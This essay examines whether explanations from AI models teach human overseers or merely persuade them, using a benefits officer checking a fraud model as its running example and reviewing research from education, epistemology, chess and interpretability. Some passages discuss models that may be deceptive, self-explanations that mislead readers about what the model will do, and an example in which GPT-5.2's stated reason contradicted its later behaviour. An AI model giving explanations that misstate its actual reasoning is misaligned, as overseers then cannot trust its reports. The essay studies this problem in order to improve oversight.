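Even an accurate explanation has to compete with what the officer already believes about fraud. Researchers in science education have studied this problem for decades, because pupils arrive with their own ideas about motion, heat and light, and these often survive years of lessons. Posner, Strike and colleagues (1982), in *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception*, proposed four conditions that usually have to hold before a person replaces one central idea with another:

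- She is dissatisfied with the idea she has.
- She finds the new idea intelligible, meaning that she can form a coherent picture of what it says and what would follow from it.
- She finds it plausible, which here means that it fits with her other beliefs and seems able to solve the problems that defeated the old idea.
- She finds it fruitful, because it opens up new questions or uses.

To illustrate the theory, Posner and colleagues interviewed students and several instructors about Einstein's special relativity. The students had finished a unit on it in an introductory college physics course. One student, CP, had read the derivation showing that two clocks would give different times, but she still thought that time ran at one rate everywhere. She decided that the difference depended on one's frame of reference, just as potential energy depends on where one puts zero. SL, a tutor on the course,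 was comfortable saying that a moving stick gets shorter. But he thought of the shortening as a matter of perception, and felt that someone travelling with the stick had more right to say what was really happening to it. Both had fitted relativity into the Newtonian theory it was supposed to replace.

The officer did much the same when she fitted "changes of bank details" into her existing idea of fraud as something people do deliberately and try to hide. She would easily understand the sentence "the model does not consider motives", but she would find it harder to keep believing it while reading about a claimant who has changed banks twice.

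In another part of the interviews, people read an explanation of a problem about clocks and then repeated it. A student new to relativity repeated one passage without hesitation but never compared it with her own earlier attempt at the problem. A physics instructor who had not taught relativity gave a halting version of the same passage. He said he had not really been trying to recall it but using it to sort out his own ideas. A supervisor who asked both to explain the passage might well have given the student the higher mark.

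Posner and colleagues agree with part of the first view. They say that students who lack the standards by which physicists judge theories can accept relativity only on non-rational grounds, such as that the book or the instructor says it is true. To give students better grounds, they recommend showing them anomalies, which are cases that their existing ideas cannot explain. But an anomaly makes someone doubt her ideas only if she understands why they cannot explain it, thinks she has to reconcile it with what she believes, dislikes inconsistency, and has tried and failed to explain it away. When the model did not flag a claim with two changes of bank details, the officer explained this away as the model's mistake. A trainer could make it harder for her to explain away the model's behavior by showing her ten pairs of claims that differ only in whether the claimant had moved house, and asking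 her to predict the scores before she sees them.

The interviews show how people can make sense of a theory without adopting it. Posner and colleagues did not compare teaching designed around the four conditions with any other kind, so the interviews don't show that it works better.

### Learning to hold claims to account

Ford (2008), in *Disciplinary Authority and Accountability in Scientific Practice and Learning*, asks how students can learn science without either submitting to the teacher or making up their own version of it. He starts with how scientists come to accept a claim. One scientist builds a case that the claim matches how nature behaves, and others, often competitors, look for errors in the measurements, controls and analysis. The first scientist fixes the errors and tries again. Experienced scientists learn to anticipate these criticisms and apply them to their own work.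 Ford thinks students need to learn this too, because they cannot properly understand a scientific fact without some idea of how someone could have shown it to be wrong.

He reports a small study he ran with a colleague. They gave three short magazine articles to ten graduate students in biology, chemistry or physics and to ten college graduates from other subjects. Each article made a claim and gave some data to support it. The researchers asked how confident the readers were in the claim and what information would make them more confident.

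Seven non-scientists and none of the ten scientists had confidence in a claim about testing water quality, and the numbers were the same for a claim about flu infection in the home. All ten scientists questioned how the researchers behind the flu claim had collected their data, compared with two non-scientists. Six non-scientists, and no scientists, compared the flu claim with their own experience. Nearly all the scientists asked about methods before the interviewer asked what would increase their confidence. The groups were about equally confident in the third claim, about exercise, although the scientists still asked more about the data.

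This matters for overseers because the scientists were mostly reading outside their own fields, so they could not check the claims either, but they knew what to ask. An officer with the same habit would ask how often flags with this reason had turned out to be correct, and what had happened to similar claims that the model did not flag. But nobody scored the articles for accuracy, so the study did not establish that the scientists were better judges. They may only have been more suspicious. An officer who doubted every flag equally would catch more of the wrong ones, but she would also overrule more of the right ones. Ford thinks that scientists learn when to trust as well as when to doubt, and treat settled findings differently from new ones.

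People without scientific training can learn some of this. In another experiment, Ford randomly assigned school students to two kinds of teaching about experiments. One class worked in small groups on how the steepness of a ramp affects speed, then presented their methods and results for the whole class to criticise. Students from both classes later investigated how the drop of a ball affects its bounce. In the class that had presented and criticised experiments, students standardised their measurements, ran several trials, and analysed the results systematically. They did this in many different ways, which suggests that they had not just memorised a procedure.

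The teacher did not need to convince these students that any particular claim about ramps was right, because the class could argue about it and then test it on the ramp. A benefits office could use the results of its fraud investigations in a similar way. Officers could present their interpretations of the model's reasons to each other, as the seed sorters did with their managers, and then check them against how the cases turned out. If the office never sends them those results, they can still criticise each other's interpretations, but they cannot settle who is right.

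### Interpretability as teaching

Some AI researchers have begun to describe their work as teaching. Ayonrinde (2025) argues in *Position: Interpretability Is a Bidirectional Communication Problem* that a good explanation of a neural network has to be faithful to the model, understandable to the person receiving it, and effectively communicated. He thinks mechanistic interpretability has concentrated on faithfulness and given too little attention to the other two.

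His solution is to teach the person new concepts, drawn from the model's own internal representations, instead of explaining the model in concepts she already has. He proposes two methods, Pre-Explanation Learning and Mechanistic Socratic Explanation. Judging by their names, the first would teach her the concepts before she receives an explanation that uses them, and the second would teach them through questions and answers along the way. For the officer, Pre-Explanation Learning might mean spending a morning sorting old claims until she could recognise a combination of circumstances that her department has no word for. She could then understand a one-line reason that referred to it.

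All this assumes that the model contains something a person can learn. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms neural networks learn when they generalise to new data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed if the conjecture is false. Teaching an overseer requires more, because an algorithm that a specialist can understand after a year's work may be useless to someone with a few minutes for each claim.

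### Teaching grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero

The best evidence that people can learn concepts from inside a model comes from chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system, learned the game only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from its neural network and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters. They described the experiment in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) and then in a journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

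AlphaZero chooses a move by using its network to guide a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the network's activity along the continuation that the search preferred with its activity along worse ones. They represented a concept as a vector *v*, a direction in the space of possible activity. If *z*⁺ stands for the activity at a point on the better continuation and *z*⁻ for the activity at the matching point on a worse one, they looked for the sparsest *v* such that

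*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

The concept had to be at least as strongly present when play was going well as when it was not, and it had to involve as few parts of the network as possible.

Many such vectors might be useless to a learner, so the researchers first tried teaching them to another AI. They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions in which a concept was strongly present, then checked whether it chose the same moves as the full version in new positions of that type. As a control, they also trained the weaker version on random positions, and they kept a concept only if training on its positions helped more. They also discarded concepts that they could reconstruct just as well from human games as from AlphaZero's, because they wanted concepts that human players were less likely to know already.

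In the experiment, the grandmasters first solved puzzles built around the concepts, without help. They then studied positions with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. Finally, they solved new puzzles built around the same concepts. The researchers taught by example and did not describe the concepts in words. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
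|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These gains are hard to explain as deference. The grandmasters had to find AlphaZero's moves in unfamiliar positions without seeing its answers, so trusting it more would not have been enough. They also could not have repeated phrases from the lesson, because it contained none. The experiment measured what they could do, regardless of whether they felt they had understood.

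The evidence about what caused the improvement is weaker. No group of grandmasters solved both sets of puzzles without the teaching in between, and the control with random positions applied only to the AI student. The grandmasters might have improved partly through practice. They might also have noticed that AlphaZero's solutions tended to be surprising and started looking for stranger moves, without learning any particular concept. Each phase had only about a dozen puzzles, so the fourth grandmaster's gain amounts to about one puzzle.

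Grandmasters are also unusually easy to teach in this way, because they have spent years learning from games without commentary. They can also play through a continuation in their heads and judge the final position, so they could check much of what they saw from AlphaZero. The officer has neither advantage with the fraud model.

Chess is also a favourable subject because human players and AlphaZero have some concepts in common to start from. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, an earlier analysis of the network, found that researchers could read many familiar human concepts from its activity. That may not hold throughout a network. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy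 in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. Schut and colleagues also selected concepts that an AI student could learn, so their results show that some of what AlphaZero learned is teachable, but not how much.

An overseer's goal also differs from a grandmaster's. AlphaZero plays better than any grandmaster, so a grandmaster who learns to choose its moves has very probably improved. If the officer learned to predict every flag and then agreed with all of them, she would understand the model well but be useless as a check on it. She needs to predict the flag and then judge separately whether the claim is fraudulent.

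### Models that explain themselves in dialogue

The grandmasters could not ask AlphaZero why it had rejected a move. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models should explain themselves in conversation and adapt to the person they are talking to. The model would track what the person knows and finds confusing, offer clarifications before being asked, and use the person's replies to decide what to explain next. The person would gradually build their own picture of how the model works. The paper compares this to a good teacher, who expects to be judged by how much her students understand.

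The paper draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of the zone of proximal development, the range of tasks a learner can do with guidance but not yet alone. In one example, a version of AlphaZero that could talk would find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play. It would then set puzzles just beyond her ability, introduce a new concept step by step, and answer her questions. All the paper's examples are hypothetical, and it reports no experiment.

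Such dialogue could fix some of the problems with one-line reasons. The officer could ask whether two changes of bank details are always enough for a flag, and learn about the condition that the claimant has recently moved. If she said that the claimant must be hiding money, the model could correct her. Kim and colleagues worry particularly that lay people will be left behind as models become more capable, and a one-line reason gives them no chance to ask questions.

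But the officer cannot check the answers, which may be no more faithful than a written reason. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a language model may also introduce new errors when it explains itself, especially when someone asks about its limitations. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach depends on a cooperative model. For high-stakes uses where a model might be deceptive, they think methods that inspect its internals directly may be more suitable. They also suggest combining the two: researchers would alter parts of the network while the model explains what has changed, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients during awake brain surgery. A false explanation would then be harder to keep consistent with what the researchers could see. The officer could not run this test, but someone else could before the system reached her office.

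Conversations are also difficult to evaluate. Two officers might ask different questions about the same flag and form different ideas of the model. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that this makes controlled comparisons very hard. They suggest using language models to stand in for the human in some tests, while still measuring whether real people do better at a task. They also recommend that the model write a summary after each conversation, so that people can check what they understood and compare notes. Two officers with conflicting summaries would at least know that something was wrong. If both summaries repeated the same false reason, the officers would need the results of past investigations, or someone who had tested the model, to discover the error.

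## The view that overseers need good grounds for trust, not understanding

The results of past investigations, or a report from someone who had tested the model, would help the benefits officer even if she never read an explanation. People who hold the third view accept that she will have to defer to the model on many claims, and they ask whether she has good reasons to. A patient may take a drug because a regulator approved it after clinical trials, or because a celebrity recommended it. She understands little about the drug in either case, but only the trials give her a good reason to take it.

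If this view is right, an officer who does not understand the model may still have good grounds for trusting it, rather than merely having been persuaded to. Unlike persuasion, well-grounded deference depends on the evidence about the model, so she would defer less if that evidence got worse.

### Relying on reasons one cannot assess

The philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) begins with things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could imagine getting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He then considers an expert who has done the research needed to justify a belief, and a layperson who shares the belief but has not done the research. The layperson may be unable to do it, and may not even understand the expert's reasons.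 Hardwig argues that the layperson's belief is still rational if the layperson has good reasons to think the expert has good reasons for it. Otherwise, he argues, most beliefs in any complex culture would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew.

He adds that B's reasons concern only A's competence, so they are not evidence for the belief itself. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this part of the argument but agrees with Hardwig that experts' dependence on each other is important.

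Hardwig also claims that a rational person sometimes refuses to think for herself. A layperson can raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether those objections are any good. The layperson may therefore have to accept that her objection fails even though it still seems right to her. Hardwig makes exceptions for experts who are biased, lying or covering for colleagues. He thinks such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the arguments for themselves.

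Experts also defer to one another. Hardwig describes a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists collected the data, and five groups then searched more than two million photographs and found 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. If knowing something requires personally having all the evidence for it, then nobody knew what the paper reported.

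Hardwig's argument is harder to apply to the benefits office. He says a chain of appeals to authority has to end with someone who has the evidence. In the physics case it did, although the evidence was spread across many people. In the benefits office, the officer trusts her head of department, who trusts the ministry, which trusts the developers, and the developers may not know why the model gave this claim a high score. They may have evidence only that its scores are usually right. That evidence can be a good reason to trust the model, but it has to come from testing.

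Hardwig's layperson also knows less than the expert about the question they are discussing. But when a claimant has just left a violent partner, the officer may have relevant knowledge that the model lacks, and Hardwig's rule gives the officer no reason to ignore it.

### When two experts disagree

Hardwig called this kind of reliance blind. Alvin Goldman (2001) replies in *Experts* that a novice can often find evidence about which experts deserve trust. He concentrates on a difficult case, in which two experts contradict each other and the novice has no opinions about the subject that she can use to choose between them. The officer faces a similar case when the model flags a claim and an experienced fraud investigator tells her it looks clean.

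Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- assessments of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including formal credentials
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

A novice might accept an expert's conclusion because she grasps the premises and sees that they support it. Goldman calls this direct argumentative justification. It is seldom available, because many of the premises are *esoteric*, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. But she may notice that one of two experts answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, and infer that the first probably knows more and so is more likely to be right. Goldman calls this indirect argumentative justification. He warns that quick,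 smooth answers are a poor guide, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give them without knowing much.

The indirect method infers expertise from a good performance, which works only if expertise is the best explanation for that performance. This inference is weak when a language model writes the fraud model's reasons, because the language model can answer the investigator's objection fluently without any information about what caused the flag. Proposals to have AI systems debate each other before a human judge need a way around this problem. The officer can still use the parts of an argument she can check, such as a claim about what is in the file.

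**Agreement.** Suppose a second fraud model flags the same claim. Goldman uses probability theory to show when this should increase the officer's confidence. Let *H* be the hypothesis that the claim is fraudulent, and let *X* and *Y* stand for the two models' flags. The first flag supports *H* to the extent that this ratio exceeds 1:

P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not-*H*)

The second flag multiplies that ratio by another:

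P(*Y* | *X* and *H*) / P(*Y* | *X* and not-*H*)

If the first model flags 60% of fraudulent claims and 10% of honest ones, its likelihood ratio is 6. If the second model repeats 90% of the first one's flags whether they are right or wrong, its ratio is 1, and the officer learns nothing from the agreement. If it repeats 90% of the correct flags but only 30% of the wrong ones, its ratio is 3, and the combined ratio rises to 18.

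Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Two models trained on the same investigation records could agree almost as closely, because both would learn to flag the estates where investigators used to look. Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about experts who are not independent is not true in general, and that its formal proof makes an illegitimate assumption. An office with two models does not need to settle this dispute, because it can count how often the second model repeats the first one's mistakes.

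A fraud model has no credentials such as a degree, but an independent auditor can test it and report the results. The officer then has to trust the auditor as well, so she still relies on experts. Hardwig makes the same point about asking one doctor about another. She can also infer less from a model's test result than from a person's examination result. Someone who passes a medical examination probably has many related abilities that the examiners did not test, whereas a model may pass by using a shortcut, as the husky classifier did by relying on snow.

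The people who build and buy a model have financial and reputational interests in it. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The officer has similar reason to discount an accuracy figure from the firm that sold her department the model. Evidence about interests applies to AI in almost the same way, though it concerns the people behind the model.

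Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence, but a novice who cannot judge the expert's answers seems unable to tell how many were right. His solution is that a question only experts can answer at one time can be easy for anyone to answer at another. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day next century, but anyone standing there that day will be able to see. Similarly, it can become clear whether a flag was correct once an investigation ends.

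Track records are easier to collect for models than for people, since a department can run a model on thousands of old claims in an afternoon. But the record may be misleading if investigators look only into flagged claims, because nobody discovers the frauds that the model missed. A record also covers only one version of a model, and an update may change the model's errors without changing the name on the officer's screen.

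Of the grounds for trusting human experts, track records and evidence about interests carry over best to AI, and independent testing can partly replace credentials. Agreement between models helps only if they make different mistakes. Arguing well, the ground that an AI's written reasons come closest to providing, loses most of its value.

### Teaching a jury or asking it to defer

Courts have long relied on lay people to judge experts. According to *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence*, the American judge Learned Hand asked in 1901 how jurors could choose between two experts when the court needed experts only because jurors lacked the relevant experience. In 1993, the legal scholars Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller asked whether expert testimony should educate jurors or invite them to defer.

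Allen (2013), in *The Conceptual Challenge of Expert Evidence*, argues that expert evidence should educate jurors. He says a trial exists to find out what happened, because people's rights depend on the facts. If someone grabs your phone and says it is his, you can't enforce your right to it unless you can show a court evidence such as the receipt or the messages on it. The law therefore gives the decision to disinterested people who can understand the evidence and reason about it. But American rules let an expert offer an opinion without teaching jurors the knowledge behind it. If the other side's expert does the same, jurors have two opinions and no way to choose between them. Allen concludes that if nobody can present a piece of evidence in a way that educates the jury, a trial of the question it bears on cannot meet the normal aims of a trial.

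In *Expertise and the Daubert Decision* (1994), he had already considered the objection that some subjects take too long to teach. He accepted that jurors might need months of instruction in some cases, but pointed out that courts already spend months explaining complicated nonscientific matters and do not let jurors defer to outsiders on them.

American courts also look for grounds for trust before jurors hear an expert. Goldman recounts that from 1923 to 1993, courts tested whether other scientists in the field generally accepted the expert's method. The Supreme Court then replaced this test with a broader set of criteria, including peer review and general acceptance. Judges use these criteria to decide whether an expert may testify, but jurors must still decide how much of the testimony to believe.

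Studies suggest that juries can learn a fair amount. Hans, Kaye and colleagues (2007), in *Science in the Jury Box*, recruited 480 people who had reported for jury duty in Delaware and divided them into 60 mock juries. The jurors watched a videotaped trial with expert testimony on mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers and which identifies individuals less precisely than the DNA in the cell nucleus. Most had never heard of mitochondrial DNA. As a group, they understood the biology moderately well, although some defined the DNA wrongly or misjudged its relevance to the case. Comprehension was higher after deliberation and among jurors with more education.

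The prosecution told the jurors that the DNA excluded 99.98% of people. *Statistics in the Jury Box* (2007), a companion article, found little support for the legal argument that jurors overvalue such statistics. According to its abstract, some jurors made classic mistakes with conditional probabilities, but more of the errors favoured the defence than the prosecution.

Other results are less encouraging. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Enhancing fairness in DNA jury trials* reports a controlled experiment in which a model jury instruction on evaluating DNA evidence was ineffective. It also describes deliberation as inadequate. Springer, writing for an American forensic statistics centre, summarises several studies in which the strength of the expert's wording did not affect how jurors analysed forensic testimony. If jurors give a cautious conclusion nearly the same weight as a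 confident one, they may be responding more to the expert's standing than to the content of the testimony.

The Delaware jurors undermine the assumption that lay people can only defer. But each had testimony about the underlying science and seven other people to discuss it with, while the officer has one line and a few minutes. The jurors also still had to trust the laboratory, because even someone who fully understood maternal inheritance could not tell from the jury box whether a technician had contaminated the sample. In an earlier experiment that Hans and colleagues describe, people gave a DNA match less weight than probability theory seemed to require, partly because they worried that the laboratory might have made an error, and their caution may have been reasonable.

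### Judging a model by its behaviour

The philosopher Maya Krishnan has raised similar doubts about AI interpretability, questioning whether it solves the problems people invoke it for. For example, an auditor could check whether the fraud model discriminates against some estates by comparing how often it flags honest claimants in different postcodes, without understanding how it calculates a score.

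Shen (2022) goes further in *Trust in AI* and argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. He points out that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work. Heart patients who get a pacemaker check their pulse by hand at first and gradually stop as they come to trust it. Both groups rely on evidence of how the device behaves.

Shen defines trust in terms of a contract, which specifies what someone is trusting the model to do and on what data. The officer's contract might say that, on next year's claims, investigators will confirm fraud in at least 80% of flagged cases and the model will not flag honest claimants on one estate more often than those elsewhere. Evidence about the model's behaviour comes in what he calls *behaviour certificates*, such as test results or a mathematical proof about its outputs. If *S* = 1 means that the model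 fulfils the contract, and *B* stands for the certificates, the model's trustworthiness is

P(*S* = 1 | *B*)

This makes trust specific to a use, so the same certificates might justify trusting the model to rank claims for review but not to stop payments. Shen also wants people's trust to match the model's reliability, not to be as high as possible. A department would make the mistake he warns against if it judged its written reasons by how many flags officers accepted.

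Shen argues that being able to run a model on any input one chooses is both necessary and sufficient for trust, because it allows direct testing, while an explanation of the model's workings may itself be untrustworthy. But the officer cannot run the fraud model on invented claims. A pacemaker patient cannot try the device on other people's hearts either, so her confidence depends partly on tests by others. Shen also separates trust in an AI from trust in the people who deploy it, who may have conflicting interests. The officer needs both, and deciding whether to trust the deployers again raises Goldman's questions about who produced the evidence and what they stood to gain.

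Shen concedes that interpretability can require less data than testing and can help when nobody has fully specified what they want from a model. A track record is least useful when data is scarce or goals are underspecified.

### New situations and unnoticed errors

A model's record shows only how it did on past cases. If the department extends the fraud model to a new benefit, or claimants start using a new kind of bank account, the old results may no longer apply. Shen accepts this. When testers have plenty of cases like those the model will face, they can measure its performance directly. Otherwise they have to infer it from cases that differ in some way, and he acknowledges that models still generalise poorly to many kinds of data and tasks that people care about.

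Even a long record may contain few of the cases that matter. Suppose an auditor tests the model on 10,000 old claims, of which 12 come from honest people who have recently left a violent partner, and the model correctly passes all 12. At the 95% confidence level, that result is compatible with the model wrongly flagging up to 22% of such people. An explanation showing that a recent move combined with new bank details raises the score should worry the officer more than the 12 correct results reassure her.

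Deference may also leave nobody able to notice when the authority is wrong. Willard (1990), in *Authority*, calls this a dilemma because public decision-makers cannot avoid depending on experts, and it is presumptively rational for them to do so, but deferring cuts off debate. He does not think the solution is to demand that individuals master complex fields. If every officer defers to the fraud model and investigators check only the claims it flags, its errors will produce few complaints except from claimants it has already marked as suspicious.

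Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that judging the evidence for oneself is still the right ideal for experts, even if it is the wrong one for everybody else. Agreement among experts is useful to laypeople partly because the experts have not just copied each other. In the benefits office, this would mean letting officers defer while auditors examine the model independently and investigators check a random sample of claims that it did not flag. The random sample is important because it would reveal frauds that everyone in the chain had missed.

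This division of work reduces what the officer has to understand, but she still has to understand something. She might learn from an audit that the model is usually right about undeclared income and often wrong about people who have just moved. If she can use this to recognise which flags are probably mistaken, she has some of the understanding that matters for oversight, although she knows nothing about the mechanism. Shen himself recommends understanding how a model behaves instead of how it works, so he and the people who think explanation can teach disagree mainly about what to teach her.

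### What the third view predicts

An office could test these views by giving some officers a written reason with each flag, some an accurate record of how often similar flags have been right, some both, and some neither. If overseers need good grounds for trust, not understanding, officers with the record should accept more correct flags and overrule more wrong ones than officers with neither. Adding a written reason should then help little, unless it points to something they can check in the file. If explanations teach officers, the reason should improve their decisions even when they already have the record, particularly on a new type of claim that the record does not cover. If explanations mostly convey authority, officers who receive reasons should accept more flags, both correct and wrong.

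The office could also vary the track record it shows officers while keeping the written reasons the same. Officers who learn that half the flags of a certain type have been wrong should accept fewer flags if they defer on good grounds, but about as many as before if they defer to the department's standing or to a number that looks scientific.

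## How to test comprehension separately from persuasion

A department that gives its officers written reasons for a model's flags could easily ask them to rate how clear the reasons are, how satisfied they are with them, or how much they trust the model. But an officer who understands the model and one who has only become more willing to accept its flags can give the same ratings.

A false reason such as "declared rent is high relative to income" may get a higher clarity rating than an accurate one that takes longer to follow. High trust ratings are no better as evidence, since the model may not deserve the trust. Asking officers whether the reasons are accurate would not help either. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) that users cannot comment on whether an explanation is faithful to the computation behind an output.

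Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, accept that explanation aims partly to persuade, but write that persuasion comes only from understanding how the AI works, what mistakes it can make and what safety measures surround it. A trust rating cannot show whether an officer's trust came from that understanding. To find out, the department has to set officers a task that they could not do well without understanding something about the model.

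### Predicting the system on new cases

The most direct task is to predict what the model will do. In the benefits office, a simulation test could go like this:

1. One group of officers studies 40 old claims, each with the model's decision and a written reason. Another group studies the same claims and decisions without the reasons.
2. Both groups get 20 new claims, with no decisions or reasons, and predict which ones the model will flag.
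3. The department runs the model on the new claims and counts the correct predictions.
4. It compares the two groups' scores.

Only the difference between the groups says anything about the reasons, because experienced officers will get many predictions right without them.

The new claims have to come without reasons because a reason can give away the answer. An officer who reads "two changes of bank details in three months" next to a new claim can guess that the model flagged it, even if she has learned nothing about the model. Pruthi and colleagues designed their measure to avoid this. In their example, university applicants study past applications to work out how an admissions committee decides. If the committee explains its past decisions, the value of those explanations is how much they improve the applicants' predictions of future decisions, which come without explanations.

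In most of their experiments, both the teacher and the student were AI models. The teacher labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the student learned to reproduce its labels. Some students also learned from highlights, which were the 10% of words that an explanation method had scored as most important to the teacher's label. At the end, every student labelled new reviews without highlights. If *f*ₜ(*x*) is the teacher's label for a review *x* and *f*ₛ(*x*) is the student's, the student's simulation accuracy is

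P(*f*ₛ(*x*) = *f*ₜ(*x*))

An explanation method is useful to the extent that its highlights raise this probability above that of a student trained without them.

One student that trained on 1,000 reviews matched the teacher 91.5% of the time without highlights. Highlights based on the teacher's attention weights, which indicate how heavily it draws on each word, raised this to 93.9%. With highlights from LIME, the method Fleisher defends, the figure was 91.3%. LIME helped some other students slightly, but it was among the least effective of the seven methods. The methods also tended to highlight different words. LIME shared only 11% to 16% of its highlighted words with any other method, compared with 10% for a random choice of words.

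Pruthi and colleagues also highlighted the beginning of each positive review and the next few words of each negative one, so anyone who knew this code could tell the label from the highlights. A student who knew the code would get a perfect score on some tests that show explanations alongside the new cases. On this test, the highlights lowered the student's accuracy to 82.8%, because the new cases had no highlights to decode.

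The researchers then tried a similar test on 30 people. Each person read 40 film reviews with the model's labels and highlights, then predicted its labels for 20 more reviews without highlights. The model was right about 93.5% of reviews, so to stop people from scoring well just by judging the reviews themselves, the researchers chose reviews so that the model had mislabelled half of them. People were right 68% of the time after seeing LIME's highlights, 69% after seeing attention highlights, and 75% after seeing randomly chosen words highlighted. With ten people in each group and wide variation between them, these differences were not statistically significant. The experiment does not show that random highlights are better, but it gives no sign that people learned from the real ones.

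Training AI students on thousands of examples is much easier than recruiting enough people. But an AI student's improvement shows that the explanations contained something learnable, not that an officer could learn it from 40 claims.

### Predicting the system on altered cases

A new claim may differ from earlier ones in dozens of ways, so a wrong prediction doesn't reveal what the officer misunderstood. An experimenter can narrow this down by changing one or two details of a claim the officer has just read and asking her what the model would do now.

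In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) adapted this test to explanations written by language models. They called how well an explanation lets people infer the model's answers to related questions its *counterfactual simulatability*. In one example, GPT-4 said that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people seldom eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. The explanation was factually correct but misled the reader about the model's next answer.

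The test had four steps:

1. The model answered a question and explained its answer.
2. Language models wrote further questions on which the explanation seemed to have some bearing.
3. People inferred from the explanation how the model would answer each of these questions. The researchers discarded any question whose answer the explanation did not imply.
4. The model answered the remaining questions.

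When people use an explanation to infer how the model will answer a set of questions, the explanation's *precision* is the share of those questions on which the model's answer matches what they inferred. Its *generality* is one minus the average similarity between the questions. "Humans do not eat meat" is more general than "Muslims do not eat pork" because it implies answers to a wider range of questions.

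Explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had an average precision of about 80% on yes/no questions that required some general knowledge. To check that the test could detect bad explanations, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so people were following what the explanations said.

Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were, meaning how factually correct and logically coherent. They compared four explanations for each question and found almost no correlation between plausibility and precision (0.012 on one measure and 0.021 on another). Noisy ratings don't account for this, because different people's plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.38. The four explanations came from only two models, and might have varied more in precision if one had come from a much weaker model. But a person choosing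 between answers from good models faces much the same comparison, and the most plausible explanation would not have helped her predict the model's behavior any better than the others.

The study did not measure how well people would have predicted the answers without an explanation, so 80% precision may owe a lot to common sense. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added this comparison. They asked 18 language models to make yes/no predictions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and to explain them. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The similar patients came from the same real dataset and differed from the original in at most two recorded features. Mayne and colleagues calculated the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

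(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised accuracy from 80% to 86%, they would close 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%, of the gap to perfect accuracy. The results ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model that was explaining itself. Between about 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

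Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one that a different model had written for the same answer. The predictors still got roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations. The researchers take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But another capable model could supply most of the helpful information without access to the first one's workings. An officer could therefore predict a model better after reading its reasons even if they contained very little information specific to that model.

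All the predictors in that study were AI models, and people seem to benefit much less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to altered questions. The participants predicted correctly 61.4% of the time without GPT-4's explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference that could well be chance over 700 questions. Their average confidence still rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. In the same study, explanations improved the predictions of a weaker AI judge by about 30 percentage points and those of a stronger one by about 15.

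Participants also wrote down how they made each prediction, which showed where explanations helped. They did best when the explanation stated a criterion that applied directly to the altered question. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them to change a correct prediction to a wrong one. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would judge police officers to be in danger.

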